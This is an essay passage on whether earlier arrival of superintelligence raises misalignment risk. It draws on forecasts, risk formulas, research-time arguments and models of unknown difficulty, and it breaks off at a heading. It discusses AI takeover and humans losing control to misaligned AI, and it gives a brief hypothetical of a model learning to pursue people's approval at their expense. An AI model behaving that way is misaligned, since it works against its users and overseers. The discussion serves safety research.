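# Short AI timelines and the chance that superintelligence arrives misaligned

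## What the claim says

Many people who expect superintelligence within a few years also think it is more likely to be misaligned if it arrives early than if it arrives late. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and it is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. They think an early arrival is riskier because it leaves less time to learn how to prevent misalignment. The claim only compares the risk at different dates, so someone can accept it whether they think the risk is small or enormous in every year.

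The claim is usually the conclusion of a longer argument. The computing power that goes into AI is growing fast, and forecasters who extend the trend expect superintelligence within years. That leaves little time to prepare, which makes misalignment more likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, makes the whole argument in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks that superintelligence is probably a few years off and that alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current course won't allow enough. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, has a similar view. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that,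 without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government exists within a year, and he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping one under control.

Fast growth in computing power might not bring superintelligence soon, and even if it does, a separate argument is needed to link early arrival to misalignment. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note on when efforts to improve the outcome of AI do most good, offers one. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and concludes that the risk of AI takeover is quite likely lower in the later ones. AI takeover, one possible result of misalignment, means that misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future.

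### Timelines, takeoffs and what counts as short

A timeline is the length of time from now until AI reaches some stated level. A date for one level doesn't apply to another, so people who leave the level unstated easily misunderstand each other. Many forecasts are for AGI (artificial general intelligence), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled humans. Others are for the automation of AI research alone. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" in a stronger sense than usual, to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, treats a forecast of that same milestone as a forecast of superintelligence.

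Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and it can be fast or slow whether AGI arrives early or late. If AGI arrives in 2028, but further progress requires data that takes years of practice in clinics, courts and factories to gather, superintelligence might not follow until 2038. That would be a short timeline to AGI with a slow takeoff. Tadepalli describes a bottleneck of this kind. He notes that many sceptics of early superintelligence could accept that AI will soon automate AI research and still doubt that superintelligence will quickly follow, because gathering data in other fields may slow progress. He finds this plausible but does not commit to it. A late AGI could also be followed by a fast takeoff, for example if AGI arrived in 2045 and superintelligence a few months later.

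Kokotajlo's forecasts are a useful guide to what "short" means at the end of 2026, because he revises them in public. In the July interview, he gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. Forecasts like this rest on extrapolation. The AI Futures Project projects "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software. It then estimates how much effective compute is needed before a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. One way to estimate that threshold starts with how much AI already speeds up programmers. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median guesses were that the speed-up was twofold, that it would be twentyfold at the threshold, and that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. That difference has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about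 21 months. The automation of AI research as a whole comes later.

He has since brought the date forward. In the autumn METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, estimated the speedup due to AI at a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a pace that fast by November had less than a 4% chance. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. On 27 November,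 in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo said AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

Others put it later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives slightly less than even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's programme, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. A short timeline currently means roughly one to four years, and well-informed people disagree about whether AI will arrive that soon.

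### Conditional risk and total risk

Let t stand for the date at which superintelligence arrives. The conditional risk, r(t), is the probability of misalignment given arrival at that date:

r(t) = P(misalignment | superintelligence arrives at t)

In these terms the claim is that **r(t) falls as t moves later**. Total risk is the average of r(t) over all the possible dates, each weighted by its probability p(t):

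total risk = Σ p(t) × r(t)

The weights add up to 1 because the calculation assumes that superintelligence arrives at some date. In an invented example, two forecasters agree on the conditional risk for each of three dates and disagree only about how likely each date is.

| Arrival date | r(t), shared by both | p(t), first forecaster | p(t), second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 60% | 50% | 20% |
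| 2035 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 2045 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| **Total risk** | | **48%** | **39%** |

Their totals differ by nine points only because their timelines differ. If both had believed in a flat r(t) of 48%, their totals would have been the same, however far apart their timelines. News that shortens timelines therefore raises total risk only to the extent that r(t) is higher for earlier dates. A person's total risk, the figure people usually quote, also doesn't show whether that person accepts the claim.

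The AI Futures Project forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who thinks a government or a company might slow development down has to move some probability to later dates before using those forecasts as the weights p(t).

Sources also use the word "risk" to mean different things. One gives the probability of misalignment, another of takeover, and a third of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. These probabilities are not interchangeable. A misaligned system may fail to take control, or its developers may catch the fault and retrain it, so misalignment is at least as probable as takeover. Takeover also need not kill anyone. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo replied that he expects humans will probably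 lose control to misaligned AIs unless there is a substantial slowdown, which is different from everyone being dead. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction for dates, separating the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer matter, from visible takeover and from actual death. Existential catastrophe can also happen without misalignment, for instance if a handful of people use obedient AI to seize power permanently.

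Whether later timelines look better or worse can depend on which outcome is measured. Forethought treats the risk of takeover separately from the value of the future if no takeover happens. It roughly estimates that this value is 30–50% higher if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than in 2027, but that it drops again for 2045, mainly because Forethought expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. A slightly different model, it adds, could easily have reversed the ranking. Reading these figures as estimates of misalignment would wrongly suggest that Forethought thinks AI will be harder to align in 2045 than in 2035.

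### Moving the date and learning the date

"Later is safer" has a causal reading and an evidential one. On the causal reading, moving the arrival date in an otherwise unchanged world changes the risk. On the evidential reading, learning the date provides evidence about what kind of world this is. The evidential quantity is r(t) as defined above, an ordinary conditional probability. The causal quantity is P(misalignment | do(arrival at t)), where "do" is the notation in causal inference for a date that someone sets rather than observes.

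A late arrival date for superintelligence normally suggests a slow takeoff, but not when a treaty causes the delay. Suppose each improvement in AI turns out to be difficult, slow and expensive. Superintelligence then arrives late and takeoff is slow, since, as Forethought points out, the same difficulty stretches both. Learning that superintelligence will arrive in 2045 would therefore be good news, because takeoff would probably be slow and people would have more time to react. Now suppose improvements are easy, but the United States and China sign a treaty that delays superintelligence until 2045. The treaty does not make improvements any harder. Kokotajlo, who favours such a treaty, told 80,000 Hours that computing power would keep accumulating while it lasted. If the treaty then collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and run faster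 than it would have without the treaty. Capacity that is ready for a sudden jump like this is called hardware overhang.

An early arrival can also be evidence against misalignment. It makes superintelligence more likely to come from today's methods, which begin by training a model on human writing. Forethought suggests that these methods might be unusually safe because the model develops a deep understanding of human values during training. Taken alone, this would make an early date reassuring, but hurrying a system's development would not in itself make it safer.

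A government weighing a pause needs the causal reading, while a forecaster who has just read METR's findings needs the evidential one. The forecaster has learned that superintelligence may come sooner and that AI already speeds up AI research. The second finding makes a fast takeoff more likely, so the forecaster has reason to worry more even if an earlier date makes no difference in itself.

The causal reading is also complicated, because nobody can change when superintelligence arrives without changing other things. A treaty, a chip shortage and a cautious company each delay it by different means and with different side effects. It helps to ask what people who want a delay hope to gain from it.

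Someone who wants superintelligence to arrive later may want any of three things. The first is for a reliable alignment method to exist before superintelligence does. Such a person would be as content with 2030 as with 2050 if the method came first. A later date helps only by making that order more likely, and it stops helping if whatever slows AI down slows alignment research equally. The second is gradual progress, with many small steps instead of one large jump, so that people see the dangerous stage coming and can prepare with a fair idea of what the technology will look like. The arrival date is an even poorer guide to this, because a hardware overhang can make a late arrival more abrupt than an early one. The third is more time, which allows more of the useful work already under way, including the slow growth of norms and institutions, and protects against dangers nobody has yet listed.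 Aiming for more time is less targeted than aiming for alignment to come first, but it doesn't require guessing correctly which development will matter.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal from Kokotajlo's team, aims at all of these together. Under a verified agreement between the United States and China, companies may not let automated research set off a rapid intelligence explosion, so progress stays gradual. Development halts in the mid-2030s at AI that matches top human experts, and the halt can last indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so that alignment is solved before superintelligence is built. Superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years, which gives everyone else more time. If a plan like this lowered the risk, the later date would be only part of the reason.

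People who think r(t) falls have proposed four ways a later arrival could lower it. Researchers would have more years to solve alignment. Developers would see more failures in weaker systems and could correct their methods while mistakes are still recoverable. There would be more time for warning shots to occur and for institutions to act on them, where a warning shot is a visible AI failure that changes what people believe or do but falls short of irreversible catastrophe. And AI systems near human level might have longer to do alignment research before far more capable systems replace them. The opposing view is that the difficulty of alignment doesn't depend on the year, so r(t) is close to flat.

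## Research time before arrival

A later arrival lowers the risk by giving researchers more time to develop methods, such as a way of training a model to be honest or a test that shows when it isn't. How much the risk falls depends partly on how much work they do in that time. This is usually counted in person-years, so ten people working for three years do 30 person-years of work. It also depends on the methods they produce. A method lowers the risk only if the company that builds superintelligence uses it and it works on the kind of system that company builds.

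### One percentage point a year

Stephen McAleese put numbers on the whole chain at once. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, began with the chance that superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe if someone built it that year. He thought this might be 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment work. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated about 10% for the whole century, but on the assumption that humanity would first put serious effort into the problem. Some work existed in 2022, though not much, so McAleese settled on 50%. He then guessed that each further year of research would remove about one percentage point:

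r(t) = 50% − 1% × (t − 2022)

Here r(t) is the risk of existential catastrophe, not of misalignment as such. It falls to roughly zero after 50 years. The risk is 44% if superintelligence arrives in 2028, 42% if it arrives in 2030, and 27% if it arrives in 2045.

McAleese argued that researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so the risk could fall quickly and then level off. It could also fall faster over time, because more people join the field as the problem looks more urgent, and their work becomes more relevant as it becomes clearer which techniques the first superintelligence will use. He guessed that these effects roughly cancel out, so that the risk falls in a straight line. He added that even if progress is uneven, its average rate will still be linear. But any curve has an average slope, so this doesn't show how much two particular years of research would reduce the risk.

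The shape of the curve makes a large difference. The three curves below are invented variations on his model. They all start at 50% risk in 2022 and fall by one percentage point in the first year. With diminishing returns, each year removes 2% of the remaining risk. With a growing field, effort rises by 21% a year, close to the field's recent growth rate, and every person-year removes the same amount of risk.

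| Arrival date | Straight line | Diminishing returns, constant field | Growing field, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 45% | 45% | 42% |
| 2032 | 40% | 41% | 23% |
| 2042 | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 2072 | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Growth in research effort and diminishing returns can together produce McAleese's straight line. If every doubling of total effort takes the same number of points off the risk, and effort doubles at regular intervals, the risk falls by the same amount each year. But if the field kept growing at 21% a year, the roughly 300 technical researchers of 2022 would become about four million by 2072. Growth would slow long before then, and the line would flatten.

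McAleese calls his numbers very uncertain. He was comparing AI with dangers such as asteroids, whose probabilities differ by factors of thousands, so an estimate within a factor of ten was good enough for him. Someone deciding whether to delay superintelligence by two years needs a more precise one. If a year of research could lower the risk by anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percentage points, a two-year delay could lower it by anywhere from 0.2 to 20.

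### Work that more people can't speed up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, thinks person-years are the wrong measure because some research needs serial time. Each step depends on the one before, so adding people can't shorten it.

In Soares's example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that can all be done at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thinks 1,800 people over ten years would be more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four 25-year pieces. Different people can work on them at the same time, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

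If AGI is 26 years away, the project has just enough time to succeed. If AGI arrives two years sooner, the project fails. A thousand people working for the remaining 24 years would put in 24 times the required effort and still not finish, because some of the work has to be done in sequence. Soares aimed the example at researchers who advance AI capabilities and defend this by saying that their work advances alignment even more. They might complete all 900 person-years of the parallel work and still do net harm if they brought AGI forward by two years.

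Taken literally, the example makes r(t) a step function. Alignment fails if superintelligence arrives after 24 years and can succeed if it arrives after 26, but it fails after either two years or four. The example therefore gives a reason to prefer arrival in 2055 to arrival in 2030, but no reason to prefer 2030 to 2028. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, and thinks two more would help, must believe that the longest chain of research steps may be quite short. If the chain's length were uncertain, r(t) would rise gradually with time.

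Soares expects a long chain because of how science has advanced in the past. He doubts that anyone could have developed general relativity, or rebuilt algebraic geometry as Alexander Grothendieck did, without years of solitary thought. He also thinks that one generation in a field often builds technical tools around a subtly wrong idea, and the next grows up with those tools and finds a better idea. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however large the field becomes. He accepts that some work can be split among many people, such as studying how an AI system thinks, if there are good enough tools for looking inside it.

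Soares also thinks the leading alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that quadrupling their number wouldn't let them finish in about a quarter of the time. He says each new one sets off in a new direction and does little to speed up the others, though assistants and collaborators might make one of them twice as fast. In the simplest version of his argument, every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of study, so the solution arrives 30 years after the first of them started, no matter how many join later. He acknowledges that real approaches take different amounts of time, so extra people save some time. He has also tried to get several leaders to pursue one direction together, and failed.

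Readers of Soares's posts replied that independent attempts are worth more than he suggests. If a few approaches are far better than the rest, more attempts make it more likely that someone tries one of them. One reader simulated this and found that the quality of the best attempt rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, although each attempt still needs a minimum amount of time. Researchers may also converge on one direction once it clearly outperforms the others. Another reader told Soares that coordinating people is a management skill, and that researchers should expect to fail at it many times before they succeed.

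A further objection is that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, while engineering often goes much faster with more people and money, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) illustrates this disagreement with a scale of difficulty from Chris Olah of Anthropic. Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000–30,000 person-years. The Apollo moon landings, including the earlier rocketry, took about 3.5 million. P versus NP, the question of whether problems with easily checked answers are also easy to solve, had taken only about 3,000–6,000 person-years but was still open after 55 years. These are rough estimates produced with the help of AI models, but they show why more person-years don't always mean a harder problem. Apollo could be achieved by spending enough money, whereas few people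 can make progress on P versus NP at all.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* places the difficulty of alignment somewhere between that of steam engines and Apollo. It argues that most safety work consists of adding precautions and fixing faults until the result is safe enough, and seldom depends on one great discovery. If that is right, more money and people could make up for much of the research time lost if superintelligence arrives early. The paper also acknowledges that controlling something much smarter than humans might require a new field of knowledge, as steam-engine safety required thermodynamics, and that this field might be slow to develop.

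### Is alignment more serial than other AI research?

An older version of the serial argument compares alignment with the rest of AI research. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that faster economic growth was probably bad for "friendly AI" (FAI), an older term for roughly what people now call aligned AI. He thought alignment depends more than ordinary AI research on insights that build on one another. Faster growth allows more work to be done in parallel, which would help AI development more than alignment.

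Paul Christiano replied by splitting the argument into five claims. One was that alignment is harder than building unaligned AI mainly because more of its steps must be done one after another. He saw no case for giving any of the claims more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance that all five are true below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that almost any event looks improbable when broken into enough steps, including moon landings that have already happened. Christiano also questioned whether adding people to a field leaves it with less understanding by the time that understanding is needed. If a dam's safety depends on understanding the dam before building it, he argued, it would be odd to conclude that fewer people should work on it.

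In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, Katja Grace granted Yudkowsky's premise and reached the opposite conclusion. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then finish a chain of work that would otherwise pass through several people, each of whom would first have to learn what the last one knew. Growth would therefore help serial research most.

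Wei Dai, another participant in the 2013 discussion, sided with Yudkowsky and gave a numerical example. In it, unaligned AI takes 1,000 units of work and aligned AI takes 2,000, and each year people do ten units of work on unaligned AI and one on aligned AI. Without growth, unaligned AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. In both cases, alignment has received 100 of its 2,000 units by then. The slower case does leave about 65 more years in which something could change the ratio, and more time for any work that has to be done in sequence.

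Christiano's doubts concern what happens when everything speeds up together. According to Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), a record of his conversation with the grant-maker, he thought faster AI progress might leave society less prepared, but that other effects offset this and made the overall result very uncertain. His objection matters less once the arrival date is fixed. If alignment needs 25 years of sequential work and superintelligence arrives in four, the alignment work won't be finished in time, even if building AI was just as sequential.

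### Most of the work comes late

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most recent detailed count of the field, estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from his estimate of 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical matters, up from 100. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year.

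McAleese estimated each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and its published research, then chose the final number by intuition. A reader noticed that he kept revising past years' figures upward and suggested that he was still undercounting by 50–100%. The growth rate may also be too low, because he gave each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding, which inflates the early years. His two headline estimates, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of about 26% a year.

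At 21% growth a year, the field doubles in a little over three and a half years, and about half of all its work to date falls within the latest doubling period. If the number of technical researchers keeps growing at that rate from 600 in 2025, and superintelligence arrives at the end of 2032, they will do about 9,700 person-years of work from 2026 to 2032. About 1,600 of these fall in the first two years and about 4,200 in the last two, so losing the last two years would remove more than two and a half times as much work as losing the first two.

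Which years of research an acceleration removes depends on why people join the field. If they join at a steady pace regardless of AI progress, an acceleration that moves arrival from the end of 2032 to the end of 2030 removes 2031 and 2032, the two most productive years, whether AI speeds up in 2026 or in 2030. If they join because AI is visibly advancing, as McAleese expects, an early acceleration also brings in recruits sooner, so the field loses two years from when it was small. An acceleration in the final stage would still remove two years of a large field's work.

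This is the basis of an argument for moving fast now and slowing down near the end, when there will be more researchers and a dangerous system for them to study. Soares doubts that anyone will slow down. He expects several developers to reach that stage at about the same time, crucial ideas to leak, and excited people to persuade themselves that carrying on is fine. He adds that even if the extra researchers come, they can't speed up work that has to be done in sequence.

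Growth rates also give a rough idea of how long the remaining research might take. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that the field has put in 3,600–27,000 person-years so far, and guesses that this is 10–20% of what is needed. Its count is broader than McAleese's and includes academics and people who work on safety part-time. If effort keeps growing by 21% a year and returns don't diminish, finishing the other 80–90% would take about 8 to 12 years, or about 5 to 7 at 42% growth. The wide range for past effort doesn't affect this calculation, since under steady growth the time left depends only on the fraction already done and the growth rate. The post concludes that the field is very likely not on track to finish in time, and proposes more than doubling the growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

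These sums count a new recruit the same as a veteran. At 21% growth, about one researcher in six has been in the field for less than a year, even if nobody leaves. Tripling the field in a year would not triple its output that year, because newcomers are inexperienced and take up the time of experienced researchers, who are already in short supply.

AI companies are hiring too. A reader of McAleese's count estimated that the number of people working on AI capabilities grows by 30–40% a year. If so, a later arrival means more alignment researchers, but they would make up a smaller share of everyone working on AI. The smaller share would matter if each new way of building AI brought new safety problems, but not if alignment were a fixed amount of work.

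### Getting methods into the systems that matter

A published safety method doesn't protect anyone until a company adopts it. Engineers have to reproduce the result on a larger model, fit the method into the company's training process and check that it doesn't make the product noticeably worse or more expensive. A company might add a filter on a model's outputs within days, but a change to early training may have to wait for the next model.

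If adoption takes L years, only research finished by t − L can affect a superintelligence that arrives at t. In a field growing 21% a year, a one-year lag excludes about 17% of all the work done before arrival, and a two-year lag about 32%. Shortening the lag from one year to six months makes as much additional research usable as postponing superintelligence by six months. A short delay can also lower the risk even if researchers discover nothing new in that time, because developers can use it to adopt existing methods.

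Most alignment researchers work outside the companies that would have to adopt their methods. McAleese's count lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta, or about 15% of the total. Readers thought some of these figures were too low, and McAleese agreed that they might be. Even if the true numbers were twice as high, outside researchers would still have to develop most methods and persuade engineers with a release date to meet to use them. McAleese also pointed out in 2022 that building a misaligned superintelligence only requires working out how to build one, while building an aligned one also requires solving alignment. A developer that skips alignment may therefore win a race to build superintelligence.

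A method can also reach the company in time but not fit the system. Alignment researchers have already seen one large change in the design of AI. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* dates the field from 2001 and reports that, as late as mid-2022, most researchers had not begun to think specifically about aligning large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. MIRI had put its hopes in mathematical work on topics such as decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. McAleese's list shows MIRI's technical research ending in 2024, and MIRI now puts more of its effort into persuading people to pause AI.

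About 21 of the field's first 25 years came before the move to language models, but the field was small for most of that time. If it grew steadily by 21% a year, those 21 years account for only about half of the total effort up to early 2026. Some of that work doesn't depend on any particular design, so the share of effort lost in the move is smaller than half.

It is just as uncertain whether current research will apply to superintelligence. Some researchers think much of it won't, because methods that control a system of roughly human ability may fail on one that is far smarter. People now entering the field have to choose what to learn without knowing whether it will still apply. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), looked at the projects that four training programmes offer newcomers and described them as bets on where research should go.

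Research may become outdated before superintelligence arrives, which weakens the case for a later arrival. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, it will probably resemble the models researchers are studying now, and much of their work will apply. By 2045, the design may have changed. Suppose a tenth of all usable work becomes outdated each year. A field that stays at 600 people could then never have more than 6,000 person-years of usable work, because at that point it would lose 600 a year and add 600. At that limit, waiting longer would add nothing unless the field grew, its work stayed useful for longer, or AI systems began to do some of the research themselves.

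## Whether a fixed difficulty makes the date irrelevant

More years of research lower the risk only if the research makes alignment more likely to succeed. Some people think the date makes no difference, because how hard it is to align a superintelligence depends on how minds and training methods work, which doesn't change with the date. Suppose developers reward an AI system for answers that people approve of, and it learns to pursue approval at people's expense. If the method has that effect in 2028, it will have the same effect in 2045. If AI progress stalled for ten years and developers then picked up where they had left off, they would build the same superintelligence, and it would be just as dangerous.

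On this view, it doesn't matter whether superintelligence is 5 years away or 20, as long as it arrives while people one cares about are still alive. Nobody knows how to make something smarter than humans without putting everyone in danger, and people can start working on that problem now, whenever superintelligence arrives. The argument also has practical appeal, because listeners who balk at a five-year forecast may readily accept that superintelligence will come before they die.

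Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they say they can't predict the arrival date, but they treat the lethal danger as known. They compare their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but couldn't have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They conclude that people have to act without knowing the date. This advice doesn't require r(t) to be flat, because not knowing the date is no reason to delay action even if later arrival is safer.

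Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the strongest claim. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine and says he is trying to publish more proofs that it is impossible. He is impatient with experts who say they could solve the problem with more grant money, more time and a smarter team. If he is right, r(t) is close to 100% in every year. But in the paper that sets out his case, Yampolskiy defends the weaker conclusion that people can't *fully* control advanced AI. A system that nobody fully controls might still have goals its developers would accept, and the chance of that could depend on how much they had learned before building it.

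### What researchers should work on

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that researchers mostly shouldn't change what they work on when their timelines change. Despite the title, this is a separate question from whether the date affects the chance of misalignment. He estimates that at any given time it would take about 18 months to turn the best existing alignment idea into software, run basic tests and deploy it. If takeoff is further away than that, he thinks researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether they have 10 years or 100.

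Wentworth has a longer threshold for recruitment. He would let timelines affect hiring and mentoring only if AGI might be less than about five years away, because a brilliant student may need three to five years of training before making any important progress. An experienced researcher can contribute now but may already be near the limit of their skill.

The risk may still depend on the date. Wentworth says that the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years may matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival. Similarly, how long a serious illness has gone untreated can affect a patient's odds without changing the treatment. One reader of his post worried that others would remember only that timelines don't matter, and forget that Wentworth was talking about the choice of research.

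Other readers disputed even the narrower claim. One argued that some research, such as work on what it means for a system to be an agent, produces results only after many years and isn't worth starting if time is short. Wentworth replied that the foundational work worth doing solves problems that hold back many approaches at once, so it tends to produce useful results along the way. Another reader pointed out that the date is closely tied to what kind of AI becomes dangerous first, and so to whether methods for looking inside current models will work on it. Wentworth agreed that the kind of AI matters but thought researchers should study directly which kind it will be, because that influences the date more than the reverse.

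Wentworth's thresholds also have different implications now. In 2022 he could say that most forecasters were very confident that takeoff wouldn't begin within 18 months. At the end of 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027. Under Wentworth's rule, anyone who shares that forecast has reason to put more effort into preparing the best existing methods for use.

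### A fixed difficulty that nobody knows

The arrival date can affect the risk even if the difficulty of alignment is fixed, because the chance that researchers have overcome that difficulty can rise over time. Similarly, the length of a tunnel through a mountain is fixed, but whether the diggers will be through by 2030 depends on when they started and how fast they dig.

To make this precise, let D stand for the difficulty of alignment, measured as the number of researcher-years needed to solve it. Let E(t) stand for the researcher-years done by date t. Assume that a superintelligence is aligned if E(t) has reached D when it arrives, and misaligned otherwise. Then

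r(t) = P(D > E(t))

D is a constant, and the probability comes entirely from uncertainty about its value. As E(t) grows, it exceeds more of the values D might have, and the risk falls.

How fast it falls depends on which values of D are plausible. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, proposed a way to choose them when hardly anything is known. He meant problems that need solving only once and are hard to compare with others, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. People often don't know the difficulty of such problems even to within a factor of ten. He counts a problem as this uncertain if no tenfold range of difficulty, such as 1,000 to 10,000, has more than about a 30% chance of containing the answer.

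He suggested treating D as log-uniform between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. This means that every doubling is equally likely to contain the answer: D is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 50,000 and 100,000. The chance of success by the time people have put in z units of work is then

P(D ≤ z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

In a first invented case, D is log-uniform between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, a range that spans four factors of ten. After 1,000 researcher-years, the field has covered one of the four, so it has a 25% chance of having solved alignment and a 75% risk of having failed. After 2,000, the risk is about 67.5%, so doubling the work has lowered it by 7.5 percentage points.

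A second invented case has the same range but different probabilities. There is a 40% chance that D is below 100, a 50% chance that it is above 1,000,000, and only a 10% chance that it lies in between, where it is again log-uniform. The risk is 57.5% after 1,000 researcher-years and about 56.75% after 2,000, so the same doubling lowers it by only three-quarters of a percentage point.

| Researcher-years done | Risk, first case | Risk, second case |
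|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 57.5% |
| 2,000 | 67.5% | 56.75% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 25% | 52.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 50% |

Someone who holds the second set of beliefs is more optimistic at first and gains a tenth as much from each doubling. The benefit of a later date is proportional to the probability that D lies between the amount of work done by the earlier date and the amount done by the later one. The fixed-difficulty view is therefore nearly right for people who think alignment is almost certainly either very easy or close to impossible, but wrong for people who think its difficulty could well be in between.

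On these figures, how much a year of delay lowers the risk depends on how fast the field grows. If total effort keeps growing by 21% a year, each year of delay lowers the risk by about two percentage points in the first case and about 0.2 in the second. If the field stays the same size, each further year lowers the risk by less. For example, if 100 people work in the field and it has done 1,000 researcher-years, the next year lowers the risk in the first case by about one point. Once it has done 10,000, another year lowers that risk by a tenth of a point.

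In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) concludes from diminishing returns of this kind that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early, and on risks that might come early, because fewer others will have worked on them by then. Timelines would then affect what people should do even when the problem's difficulty is fixed.

### When the assumption fails

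Log-uniform beliefs are a starting point for people who know very little. Cotton-Barratt also discusses a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and has been proposed for the difficulty of building AGI. Under this distribution, each doubling of effort solves the same share of the cases that are still unsolved. Mathematics seems to have worked roughly like this, since mathematicians settled a fairly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while their numbers grew exponentially. In both models, one more researcher-year is worth about half as much once total effort has doubled.

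Both go wrong if people know something about what the task involves. Suppose a problem consists of one insight of unknown difficulty and 1,000 researcher-years of routine work. Then nobody can solve it in fewer than 1,000 researcher-years, even if the insight comes early, and the chance of success may rise sharply soon after that point. Alignment could be like this. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* predicts a long final stage in which researchers basically know what to do and are still reducing the chance of failure. If so, superintelligence might be equally dangerous whether it arrives in 2028 or 2030, because the routine work would be unfinished in both years, while the danger might differ a great deal between 2038 and 2040.

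A problem can also have a slow solution that is fairly sure to work, whether or not a faster one exists. Some people think humanity could use gene editing or brain implants to make people more intelligent, and then have those people solve alignment. That would take decades. Anyone who considers it the best hope should expect the risk to fall steeply around the time it becomes possible, and two extra years now to make little difference.

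The model also treats success as all or nothing, which makes sense for a mathematical proof but less for safety. If alignment is a matter of adding precautions, half of them may prevent some of the accidents, so the risk falls gradually even when the total work required is known. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* suggests that researchers who were 40% or 50% of the way to solving alignment might also be able to persuade the world to give them time to finish.

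Unlike fusion engineers, alignment researchers might have solved their problem already without knowing it, because nobody has tried current methods on a superintelligence. Engineers who have worked on a fusion reactor for decades without success know that its difficulty exceeds the effort so far, so they can rule out the easy values of D and spread their beliefs over the harder ones. If alignment researchers also knew that 1,000 researcher-years had failed, then in the first invented case they would put the risk at 100% if superintelligence arrived that day, and at about 90% after another 1,000. But they can't rule out the easy values, so the 40% in the second case doesn't disappear when the field has done 1,000 researcher-years and still has no method it trusts.

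### Which difficulties people find plausible

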